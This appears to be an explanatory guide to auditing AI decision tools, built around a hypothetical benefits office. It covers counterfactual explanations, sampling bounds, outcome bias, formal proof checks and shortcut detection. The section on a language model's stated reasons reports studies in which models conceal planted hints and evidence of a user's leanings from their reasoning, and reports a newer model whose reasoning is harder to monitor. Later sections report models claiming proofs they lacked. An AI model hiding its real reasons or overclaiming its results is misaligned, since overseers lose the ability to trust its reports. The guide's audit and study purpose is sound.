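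Both statements are true of the tool, but the first sounds like an ordinary application of the benefit rules, so a household that received only that one would not learn about the shortcut. An office that answers a request for an explanation with a counterfactual should also disclose the other changes it found, or at least any that have no basis in the rules.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models in medicine, warns against combining the two kinds of account into one score. A model may be good at citing facts that support its present answer but bad at naming a realistic change that would justify a different answer, or the reverse. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) directly tests counterfactuals that a language model proposes itself. The model edits the input as little as it can to change its own prediction, and the experimenters check whether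 the prediction really changes, which an auditor can also do in a minute.

In a case as small as the benefits example she hardly needs attribution, because the four scores already contain everything it could tell her.

### A language model's stated reasons

If the tool is a language model, the auditor can ask it why it recommended refusal, or read its reasoning text if the office stored it. Since 2023, researchers have tested these explanations mainly by planting something that influences the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

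Young describes two earlier studies. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features steered the models' answers on a set of reasoning tasks, but the models' reasoning didn't mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The models' unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than their faithful reasoning, so length doesn't indicate faithfulness.

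Young repeated the design in 2026 with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and then once with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. A case counted as influenced if the model switched to that wrong answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 influenced cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was also higher when the prompt presented the answer as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key (79.4%) than when it presented it as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation (35.5%).

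These rates are higher than Chen's, but they don't show that models have become more honest. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Chen's, and Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgment and perhaps a changed model. The rates also depend on the judge. When Young used keyword rules and a panel of other models instead of a single judge model, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, rose from 68.3% to 98.9%. An auditor shouldn't apply any of these percentages to an untested tool.

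Young also found, using a rough keyword count, that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained an acknowledgment, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. An office that keeps the polished explanation and throws away the reasoning text may therefore lose most of the admissions. However, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion study, cites work that probed models' internal activations and found that some models settle on an answer early, then keep writing reasoning that plays no part in reaching it.

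In all these tests, the influence was in the question itself, but a benefits tool might instead pick something up from a document it retrieves. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, compared the two routes in 15 open-weight models. They wrote scenarios such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and added identically worded evidence of the user's leanings either to the user's message or to material that a software tool returned. They then counted how often, when an answer followed the user's leanings, the reasoning stated a decision to tailor it.

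All 15 models stated it less often when the evidence came through the tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap. The experiment concerned opinions, not eligibility rules. Language models did the marking, but the pattern held with a second marking model. An auditor of a tool that fetches its own documents should be more wary of gaps in its reasoning, and should vary the retrieved documents as well as the claim.

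Reading the reasoning closely may not help much either. According to *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, when a model reached opposite answers to the same question, its two reasoning texts were nearly as similar as texts that led to the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning became significantly less similar when its answer changed. With the other models, an auditor comparing the reasoning behind a refusal and a grant might find much the same argument in both.

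The best opposing evidence comes from Mayne and colleagues, who reasoned that a faithful explanation should help predict what a model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, short descriptions of people and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave. Other models then predicted each model's answer for a slightly different person, first without its explanation and then with it.

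They reported the gain as a share of the possible improvement, (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀), where A₀ is the accuracy without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it. If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain was between 11% and 37%, depending on the model. A model's own explanations raised accuracy more than explanations written by another model that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about that model that other models lack.

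But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it did swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

These results are compatible with the planted-hint experiments. Suppose the benefits tool explains its refusals by citing income and household size. That explanation may help an auditor predict most of the tool's recommendations, and so count as informative by Mayne's measure, but still leave out the paper form, which is the kind of omission she is looking for. Benefit claims are more like the descriptions in Mayne's study than like exam questions with planted hints, so a model's explanation is worth having as a hypothesis that she can test by changing the claim.

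Newer models may give auditors less to work with. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports in its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that people are substantially less able to monitor the model through its reasoning than they were with GPT-5.6.

### What may go on file

A reconstruction may go on file as an account of the basis for the tool's output if whoever made it ran the original version on the original inputs, reproduced the output, and tested the explanation by changing the factors it names. It should be labelled as a late addition, as the PCAOB requires for audit files, and kept out of any field meant for reasons recorded at the time of the decision.

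Less complete work can go on file too, as long as the label doesn't claim more than the work supports:

| What the auditor or office managed to do | What the label may state |
|---|---|
| Reproduced the output but varied nothing | The output is reproducible and its basis is unknown |
| Ran a later version because the supplier had retired the original | How the later version treats this claim |
| Obtained an attribution or a model's own account but didn't test it | An untested explanation, with the method or prompt that produced it |
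| Couldn't rerun the claim at all | Nobody can reconstruct the basis, and why |

For the household in the example, supposing the tool behaved as in the table of scores, the note might read:

> The office's data team added this after-the-fact reconstruction on 5 October 2026 because the file held no reason. We ran the original version of the decision aid on the stored claim 20 times with the original settings, and it recommended refusal each time. It recommended a grant when we changed the income to 1,990, and also when we changed the form from paper to online. Changing the reference number made no difference. We do not know what the caseworker relied on.

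The note would help the office answer a data protection request about what the tool did with the household's data. It wouldn't serve as the office's reasons for refusing in a Canadian court, since those courts distrust reasons that an authority supplies later. The office may also be reluctant to file the note, because it shows that a correct refusal depended partly on a sheet of paper. If the office files only the reconstructions that point to income, the next auditor will get a false picture of the tool, even though each note is true.

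## Verifying outputs against outcomes

Reconstructing the basis of a single refusal takes a lot of work, and the benefits office issues about 3,000 a year. To find out how often the tool is wrong, the auditor has to compare many of its recommendations, whatever their basis, with the right answers. She has already done this for 300 claims. How far she can rely on the result depends on how she sampled the claims and how accurate her own answers were.

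### Choosing a reference answer

Some reference answers come from later events, such as whether a borrower repays a loan, and people's opinions of the model have little effect on them. But the recorded event may not be the one that matters. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, mentions the practice of estimating how much care patients need from how much their care cost. A very ill patient who couldn't get to a doctor would count as needing little care.

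*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* analyses a similar problem with arrest records. Arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. A model that uses people's neighbourhoods as an input may therefore predict arrests better, but crimes worse, than a model that doesn't. An auditor who compared the two using arrest records would then choose the model that is worse at predicting crime.

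The benefits office might use successful appeals to count the tool's errors. Suppose the tool wrongly refuses 100 households a year, and 20 of them appeal and win. If the office counted only those appeals, it would report that 0.7% of its refusals were wrong, when the true figure was 3.3%. It would learn nothing about wrong grants, because households don't appeal against those.

An independent expert can supply an answer for every claim, including those that no later event will settle, as the benefits auditor did when she worked through the rules. But the expert may make the same mistakes as the tool. If caseworkers have wrongly counted lodgers as household members for years, a tool trained on their decisions will probably do so too, and a caseworker from the same office may mark its answers correct. According to *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, nobody can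 detect this kind of bias from observational data alone, because a difference between two groups in the recorded answers may be real or may come from the people who recorded them. Checking the answers almost always requires experts in the field, who may have to examine some cases in more detail.

The auditor should write down her own answer to each of her 300 claims before looking at the tool's recommendation, so that automation bias doesn't affect the audit. She could also ask someone from outside the office to work through 30 of the claims without seeing her answers or the tool's. If the two reviewers disagree about whether a couple forms one household, she should report that the rules leave room for judgment on that claim.

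When the rules settle a claim mechanically, a formal check, such as a short program that applies the rules, can supply the answer. But the program can only apply the rules it was given. If both it and the tool use last year's income limit, they will agree on the same wrong answers.

### What 300 clean cases show

If the tool gets a share *p* of all claims wrong, the probability that *n* randomly drawn claims are all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 300 claims, that probability is about 22% if the error rate is 0.5%, 5% if it is 1%, and 0.2% if it is 2%. Finding no errors in 300 claims is therefore strong evidence against an error rate of 2%, but not against one of 0.5%.

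By a common convention, the auditor rules out error rates that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. She sets (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solves for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 300 clean cases, the upper bound is 0.99%, or about 200 wrong recommendations among the year's 20,000. Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

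The bound means that if the true error rate were 1% or more, a sample of this size would be free of errors no more than about one time in 20. It isn't an estimate of the error rate, which may be zero. Nor does it strictly mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, because that chance also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand.

To bring the bound down to 0.1%, or 20 wrong recommendations a year, she would need about 3,000 cases without an error. A single error among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%, or some 310 claims a year. She can't keep replacing wrong cases until she has 300 correct ones, because almost any tool would eventually pass such a test.

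The calculation assumes that she drew the claims at random from the whole year. If the office chose the files for her, the formula doesn't apply, however many she checked. Drawing whole batches is also risky. If a scanner misread incomes for a week in March, 300 claims from three days in June would miss the fault, while 300 from across the year would have a fair chance of including some affected claims.

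The calculation also assumes the auditor notices every error. If she catches only 80% of them, her clean sample limits the errors she would catch to 0.99%. The bound on all errors is then 0.99% divided by 0.8, or about 1.2%, which is about 250 claims a year.

She can measure her catch rate by having a colleague slip 20 deliberately wrong recommendations into the pile. If she finds 16 of them, her catch rate is probably between 56% and 94%. If it is 56%, the bound on the tool's error rate rises to 1.8%. This correction works only for errors she misses by chance. If the tool misapplies a rule and she misunderstands it the same way, she will miss every resulting error, however many claims she checks.

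### Sampling refusals separately

The error rate among refusals can be much higher than the 1% bound for all claims. The 300 claims include about 45 refusals, and finding no errors in 45 cases gives an upper bound of 6.4%. On this evidence, the tool could have wrongly refused up to about 190 of the year's 3,000 refused households.

The auditor could reduce that number without checking any more claims in total. She would divide the year's claims into refusals and grants and draw a fixed number from each. She could also keep her original sample and add 255 randomly chosen refusals. If every recommendation were correct, the bounds would be:

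| Claims checked | Possible wrong refusals | Possible wrong grants |
|---|---|---|
| 300 at random (about 45 refusals and 255 grants) | 190 (6.4%) | 200 (1.2%) |
| 150 refusals and 150 grants | 60 (2.0%) | 340 (2.0%) |
| 300 refusals and 255 grants | 30 (1.0%) | 200 (1.2%) |

The even split uses the same number of claims as the first design and cuts the possible number of wrong refusals by about two thirds, but the auditor learns less about wrong grants. That is probably a good trade if a wrong refusal leaves a family without money for food and a wrong grant costs the office a modest sum. An auditor whose main concern is overpayment might reasonably choose differently.

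When the auditor samples refusals and grants separately, each bound in the table has its own 5% risk of being too low, so the risk that at least one of the pair is too low can be nearly 10%. To estimate the overall error rate, she also needs to weight each sample's error rate by that group's share of the office's claims. Refusals make up only 15% of claims, so if she found three errors among 150 refusals and none among 150 grants, the estimate would be 15% of 2%, or 0.3%. Pooling the samples would give three errors in 300 claims, or 1%, which is too high because refusals are overrepresented.

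### Outcomes that depend on the decision

A bank can count defaults among the applicants it accepted for loans, but it never finds out whether those it refused would have repaid. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) called this *The Selective Labels Problem*. D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data available for judging a new system come from the decision system it is supposed to improve.

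Assuming that the refused applicants resemble accepted ones with similar records doesn't solve the problem. A loan officer may have turned some of them down because of something said at the interview that isn't in the data, and those applicants may have been worse risks than their records suggest.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method that uses differences in strictness between decision-makers. Suppose a bank randomly assigns 1,000 applications to each of two loan officers, and one approves 900 while the other approves 700. From the first officer's 900, the bank removes the 200 that its model scores as riskiest. It then compares defaults among the remaining 700 with defaults among the stricter officer's 700. The bank knows what happened to these borrowers, and random assignment makes the two groups of applicants comparable. It still doesn't know whether the 100 applicants refused by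 the more lenient officer would have repaid. To find out, it would have to lend to some of them, which may be expensive.

Courts face the same difficulty with defendants awaiting trial, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date. D'Amour describes methods that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed for such cases. They used a randomised trial in which chance decided whether the judge saw a risk tool's recommendation. The two groups of cases should then contain about the same number of defendants who would misbehave if released. If fewer released defendants misbehave in one group, the judge must have held more of the risky ones in that group. The researchers could therefore compare the judge's accuracy with and without the tool, but couldn't measure either in absolute terms. They found that the recommendations didn't make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate.

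The benefits auditor avoids this problem as long as she works from the rules, because she can apply them to a refused claim as easily as to a granted one. The problem would return if the office used a tool to detect forged payslips and investigated only the flagged claims. The office would then know how many flags were false alarms but not how many forgeries the tool had missed. To find out, it would also have to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims.

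### Updates and changing claims

The bound of 1% applies to the year the auditor sampled. If the supplier installed a new version on 1 September, only about 100 of her 300 claims will have gone through it. A hundred clean cases give a bound of 3%, so the office has much weaker evidence about the version it now uses than about the year as a whole.

Before installing each new version of the tool, the office can run it on the same 300 claims and compare its outputs with the auditor's reference answers. The supplier shouldn't have access to these answers, or it might tune the tool to pass. The office also has to update them whenever the rules change. Even then, testing on old claims can't show how well the tool will handle kinds of household that have only recently begun to apply.

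The office therefore needs new samples as well, and it can spread them over the year. Checking 25 claims a month takes no more work than checking 300 every December. If a fault raised the error rate to 5%, the first monthly sample would have a 72% chance of containing at least one error, and the first two together would have a 92% chance. An annual audit might find the same fault 11 months late. Small changes are harder to detect with small samples. At an error rate of 2%, one month's sample would have only a 40% chance of containing an error. Each monthly sample would also include only about four refusals, so a fault that affected refusals alone could go unnoticed for much longer, which is another reason to sample them separately.

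The office should decide in advance what result would make it act, much as banks following the Federal Reserve's guidance compare a model's results with preset performance thresholds. Otherwise, it will be tempted to explain away each error as a one-off.

### Reviewers who know how things turned out

The auditor may also have to judge how carefully the office chose and tested the tool. By then she knows that all 300 recommendations were right, and knowing this may make the office's preparations look better to her than they were.

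Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, demonstrated this effect in five studies with undergraduates. In one case, a doctor decides to perform a heart operation that would relieve a patient's pain and probably lengthen his life, but that kills 8% of patients. The patient survives in one version and dies in the other. The students had all the relevant information that the doctor had, and it was the same in both versions, but they rated the doctor's thinking as better when the patient survived. The students who were asked said that the outcome shouldn't affect their ratings.

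The first of these studies had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 692 people, using separate groups for the good and bad outcomes, and found the effect again. *Looking back on the London Olympics* (Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch) distinguishes the effect from hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was more predictable than it was, and describes the two as independent. A reviewer who guards against one may therefore still be subject to the other.

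It is still reasonable to learn from outcomes. The students already knew everything relevant about the decision, so they learned nothing more about the doctor's thinking from the patient's death. The auditor, however, knows very little about how the tool works, and 300 correct answers are good evidence that it gets most claims right. They are much weaker evidence that anyone tested the tool before the office began using it, because an untested tool may happen to be accurate.

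The simplest precaution is to assess the office's preparations before checking any recommendations, or to give that job to a colleague who hasn't seen the results. *Trust the process not the product* (Colorado Division of Probation Services, 2019) offers advice on case reviews that also suits this audit. It suggests that reviewers consider what was known at the time of a decision, and ask staff who rely on general rules how they would handle different scenarios. An auditor might ask a caseworker who says "we always follow the tool" what she would do about a household whose income had dropped the week before it applied.

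### Outputs that a computer can check in full

Some outputs don't need sampling, because a computer can check every step. Mathematical proofs are the clearest example. In the programming language Lean, a mathematician or an AI system can write a proof as code, and the computer accepts it only if each step follows from earlier ones. Lean's keyword "sorry" marks a missing step, so a reviewer must check that the proof doesn't use it or add unproved assumptions. After that check, it doesn't matter how the author found the proof or whether they can explain it.

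On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one proof and revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found these problems in an internal audit. Later press reports credited outside experts.

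The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are about 2.4% of the total, but that isn't the model's error rate. Some of the revisions only clarified the text or updated a citation, and a day was far too short for anyone to check the other manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is most concerned about manuscripts without a Lean version. If a panel checked a random sample of 59 of those manuscripts and found no errors, it could conclude that fewer than 5% are faulty, with the same confidence as in the benefits audit.

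The collection also isn't a fair sample of the model's work. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* explains that OpenAI published the results it considered significant enough. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also release the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell how often the model fails, even if every published proof is correct.

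A formal check can also mislead people about what it has verified. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They take the true statement that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and give a faulty proof that factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write this faulty argument in Lean, it produced a correct proof with the right factors, and Lean accepted it. A reader who knew only that the proof had passed might have trusted the faulty written version.

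Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's much longer proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids, announced in September. In one lemma, the written proof claims an estimate that uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version uses five and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the written proof and the code prove different bounds by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other, because the Lean code supports the theorem without confirming the written argument, but they don't claim that the proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs.

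A computer can confirm that a proof establishes the theorem as written in code, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the code states the theorem people care about. A formal check also can't establish whether a result is important. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had been checked in Lean.

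The benefits office could check many of its outputs in full too. A program that applied the rules on income, residence and household size could go through all 20,000 claims overnight. The auditor would no longer need a bound based on sampling for the claims those rules settle, but she would still have to check that the program contained the current rules and that the office had entered the claims correctly. A person would still have to check claims that depend on whether two adults form one household.

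## Testing whether right answers were reached the wrong way

An auditor can check whether the tool's recommendations are right by comparing them with the results of a program that applies the benefit rules to every claim, but this doesn't show how the tool reached them. The tool may still be refusing claims because they came in on the old paper form. To detect a shortcut like this, she has to run the tool on claims for which the shortcut and the rules give different answers. She can look for such claims in the office's records or create them by altering copies of real ones.

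### Why accuracy tests miss shortcuts

Suppose the tool ignores income and recommends refusing every paper claim. Households over the limit nearly always use paper and the rest nearly always claim online, so only 80 of the year's 20,000 claims break the pattern. The tool gets all 80 wrong and is still right on 99.6% of claims. A random sample of 300 claims has a 30% chance of containing none of the 80, in which case the auditor would find no errors. A larger sample would include some of them, but the tool would still look very accurate unless she noticed what the errors had in common.

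Developers usually test a model on cases they held back from its training data. This doesn't help much in detecting a shortcut if those cases come from the same source as the training data, because the shortcut works on them too. The pneumonia network that rated asthma patients as low-risk is an example. The extra care that kept those patients alive had affected the test records as much as the training records, so rating asthma patients as low-risk would have improved the network's test score.

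*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how the problem came to light two decades earlier. The project had trained several kinds of model, and one of the less accurate ones produced rules that people could read. One rule stated that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The researchers concluded that the neural network must have learned the same thing. They knew ways to correct it for asthma but rejected it because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For example, it might have rated pregnant women as low-risk if they too had received extra treatment.

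Chest X-ray models have learned to use shortcuts in the images. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) discusses models that detect a collapsed lung partly by recognizing the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat it. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed, so a model that relies on drains is least useful for patients who still need a diagnosis. In experiments on two public datasets, performance fell when the researchers excluded images with drains.

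Models for detecting COVID-19 had similar problems. *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* (2020) describes an investigation that found high-scoring systems often relied on shortcuts. One known shortcut is the patient's position in the X-ray. A model can also score well by recognising the hospital, if most of the COVID-19 images come from one hospital and most of the healthy ones from another.

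### Right answers with faulty reasoning

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a model gives a right answer with bad reasoning. The study tested GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that accepted images, on 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model had to describe the image, recall the relevant medical knowledge and then reason to an answer, and physicians marked each part.

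GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, against 77.8% for physicians working without reference books or the internet. But for 35.5% of its correct answers, or about 60 of 169, at least one part of the explanation was flawed, most often the description of the image. In one case, the model correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but didn't recognise that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, came from the same disease.

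Only one physician marked each question in the main analysis, and a second physician who marked 34 of them agreed only moderately about the image descriptions. The study also measured what the model wrote, which may differ from how it reached the answer.

Mathematics offers a stricter test, because a proof consists of its reasoning. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, some within hours of the problems' release and others later. Leading models already did about as well as top human competitors in contests that ask only for a number. On the olympiad proofs, the best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and the models nearly always claimed to have solved the problem. One common fault was asserting that a pattern found in small cases always holds, which can produce the right number when no proof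 is required.

Newer models score very differently on the same test. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% and GPT-5.4 95.2% on the 2026 olympiad, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.0%. So an auditor shouldn't cite the 2025 scores as evidence that current models can't write proofs.

*Beyond Benchmarks* also asked models to prove statements from recent mathematics papers that had been altered to make them false. A model passed if it pointed out that the statement was false or admitted that it had no proof. GPT-5.5 passed 71.7% of the time, GPT-5.4 37.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 4.5%. A test containing only provable statements would not have revealed this weakness. The benefits auditor has a similar gap in her evidence, because she has only seen the tool recommend grants for households that could support their claims.

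### What models score without the evidence

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested AI models on medical questions with and without the accompanying images. On NEJM questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% when the images were removed. Some of the remaining accuracy may be legitimate, because the questions also describe the patient, and a doctor can often make a good guess from the description. The researchers therefore selected 175 questions that clinicians said should be impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with the image and 37.7% without it, while random guessing would score 20%.

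The researchers then replaced the four wrong options in each question with irrelevant ones from other questions, which should make a question easier. With the image, GPT-5's accuracy rose to 90.9%. Without it, accuracy fell to 20%, the rate expected from guessing. The model had apparently been using the familiar wrong options to work out the right one, perhaps because some of the questions were in its training data.

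GPT-4o, an older model, scored only 3.4% on the 175 questions without images because it often declined to answer. An auditor should want a tool to decline when evidence is missing, even though this lowers its accuracy score.

Later studies found similar results in newer models. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models from 2025 on six benchmarks, and without any images the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. In *MedQA-MM* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 32.1% with only the answer options, 61.6% with the question text added, and 73.3% with the image as well. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on questions from ten fields. At least one of the five answered correctly without the image on 46.1% of the questions.

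Reading the models' explanations wouldn't have exposed the problem. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On questions outside its training data, it outscored radiologists by more than 10 percentage points on average. It also wrote explanations comparable to those of models that were given the images.

These studies show that a model can pass many of the tests without the decisive evidence, but not that it ignores the evidence when it has it, and Asadi and colleagues explicitly don't claim this. A model may read an X-ray properly when there is one and guess when there isn't.

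### Swapping the evidence

A stronger test replaces the evidence with evidence for a different answer. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight systems yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether the patient had a particular finding. They then repeated the question with another patient's X-ray, for which the correct answer was either the same or the opposite. The system should have kept its answer in the first case and changed it in the second.

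For the questions each system had originally answered correctly, the researchers subtracted the share of answers that changed in the first swap from the share that changed in the second. A perfect reader of X-rays would score 100 percentage points, and a system that ignores the image would score zero. The four systems that used the image scored between 23 and 42 points.

The medical model LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question and scored zero. When the image changed, Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers if the right answer had also changed and 13.6% if it hadn't. It was reacting to the change of image but not to what the image showed.

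Measuring accuracy alone could have missed all this. One part of the question set contained only patients who had the finding being asked about. A language model that never received the X-rays scored 91.8% on that part, and answering yes every time would have scored 100%.

### Stripping the granted files

The benefits auditor can combine removal and swapping. Suppose the benefit is for households in which an adult is too ill to work, so every grant requires a medical report as well as an income within the limit. She copies the files for the 255 correct grants in her sample, removes the medical reports and runs the copies through the same version of the tool, away from the live system so that no household receives a letter. The tool should now recommend refusal or ask for the missing report.

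She also has to remove any summary of the report elsewhere in the claim, or the tool could use that instead. If the tool is a language model, she shouldn't tell it that anything is missing, because a warning could make it more careful than it is with ordinary claims. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse on most types of question when they told it there was no image and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so.

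Suppose the tool still recommends "grant" for 230 of the 255 files without the medical evidence. Those 230 recommendations did not depend on that evidence. All 255 were correct, perhaps because few applicants for this benefit are well enough to work. If the sample is typical, the tool would have recommended roughly 15,000 of the year's 17,000 grants without a medical report. Once that becomes known, people who are not ill may start to apply, and the tool's accuracy would fall.

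The other 25 recommendations changed, but the auditor doesn't yet know whether the missing reports caused this. She should also run the 255 files with the reports included and an irrelevant page, such as a covering letter, removed. If that changes 20 recommendations, the tool is unstable, and the 25 earlier changes are little evidence that it uses the reports.

She can then put a different report into each file, with the name and date of birth altered to match. One version uses a report from another claimant who is too ill to work, and the other uses a report that finds the claimant fit for work. The pattern across the three tests shows what the tool does with medical evidence:

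| How the tool treats the report | No report | Another ill claimant's report | A report that finds the claimant fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| It uses the findings | Refuse or ask | Grant | Refuse |
| It checks only that a report is attached | Refuse or ask | Grant | Grant |
| It ignores the report | Grant | Grant | Grant |
| It grants unless the findings count against the claimant | Grant | Grant | Refuse |

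The 230 unchanged files fit either of the last two rows. If the tool ignores reports, the office has no automated check on illness. If it reads them and grants the claim unless the findings are unfavourable, the office could fix much of the problem by rejecting incomplete claims before they reach the tool.

The second row describes a tool that would pass the removal test without using the content of any report. This could happen if a supplier trained the tool mainly to detect missing documents. Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline when an image was blank or belonged to a different case. Before training, the models answered as if they had the right image in 45% to 88% of such cases, depending on the model, compared with 3% to 18% afterwards. The training eliminated the problem for blank images, and the remaining failures mainly involved images of the right kind from the wrong case.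 However, in four training runs of one model, the trained model also declined to answer between 3.5% and 25% of questions that had the right image.

### Why removal proves little about refusals

Suppose the auditor also removes the medical reports from the 45 refused files, and the tool still refuses all 45. She has learned almost nothing, because a tool that uses medical reports should refuse a claim without one, and a tool that ignores them would still refuse because of whatever led it to refuse before.

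A decision to grant requires every condition to be met, so removing the evidence for any one of them should turn it into a refusal. A refusal should stand whatever evidence is removed, because removing evidence can't make a household eligible. Lotfinia and colleagues saw the same effect when they replaced every X-ray with a photograph of a cat. The multimodal systems that normally used the image then answered no whenever they answered a question about whether a finding was present. They therefore kept their correct negative answers, although the photograph gave no evidence that a patient was healthy.

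To test a refusal, the auditor has to supply the condition that the claim failed to meet. Suppose 20 of the 45 households met every other condition but had reports that found the adult fit for work. She replaces each report with one showing that the adult is too ill to work. A tool that uses the findings should now recommend granting all 20 claims. If it recommends granting only six, the other 14 refusals depended at least partly on something else.

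For households over the income limit, she can lower the income to 1,990, as she did for the single claim. She can also leave the income unchanged and change every paper claim to an online one. If 38 of the 45 refusals turn into grants after that edit, she has found a shortcut that affects most of the sample, even though all 45 refusals were correct.

### Irrelevant details, other places and different groups

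The form is one of many details that shouldn't affect a recommendation. The auditor can also change the order of the documents, the claimant's name or the wording of a covering letter, one at a time, across all 300 files. If reordering the documents changes 12 recommendations, the tool was right on those 12 files partly by luck.

Different models fail on different changes, so a test that one tool passed may still reveal errors in another. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested four models on altered medical cases. In 5 of 40 cases that introduced contradictions, GPT-5 no longer reached the correct judgment it had reached before, while the other three models remained correct.

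She should compare the results file by file as well as in total, because an edit that makes ten wrong recommendations right and ten right ones wrong leaves the accuracy unchanged. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark based on Japanese medical licensing exams, deals with this by sorting answers into four groups: right with and without the image, right only with it, right only without it, and wrong both times.

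Altered files may still resemble the claims the tool learned from, so the auditor should also test real claims from a place where the shortcut is less likely to work. In a rural district with poor internet access, for instance, many households within the income limit may claim on paper. Lotfinia and colleagues repeated their swaps on a second collection of X-rays and found that every system stayed in the same category, so their results are less likely to have come from a peculiarity of the first collection.

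Unusual claims are useful for the same reason. The auditor could find all 80 claims that break the pattern by searching for paper claims from households within the limit and online claims from households over it. Checking those 80 would tell her more about this shortcut than checking another 300 claims at random, which would include only about one of them. But the search works only if she already suspects this shortcut. To look for shortcuts she hasn't thought of, she can ask experienced caseworkers which claims they find odd and test those.

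Comparing subgroups can also suggest shortcuts that the auditor hadn't considered. In the tests by Ahmed and colleagues, access to the image raised accuracy by 1 percentage point in one field and 77 in another, so an average across all ten fields would have been of little use for judging any one of them.

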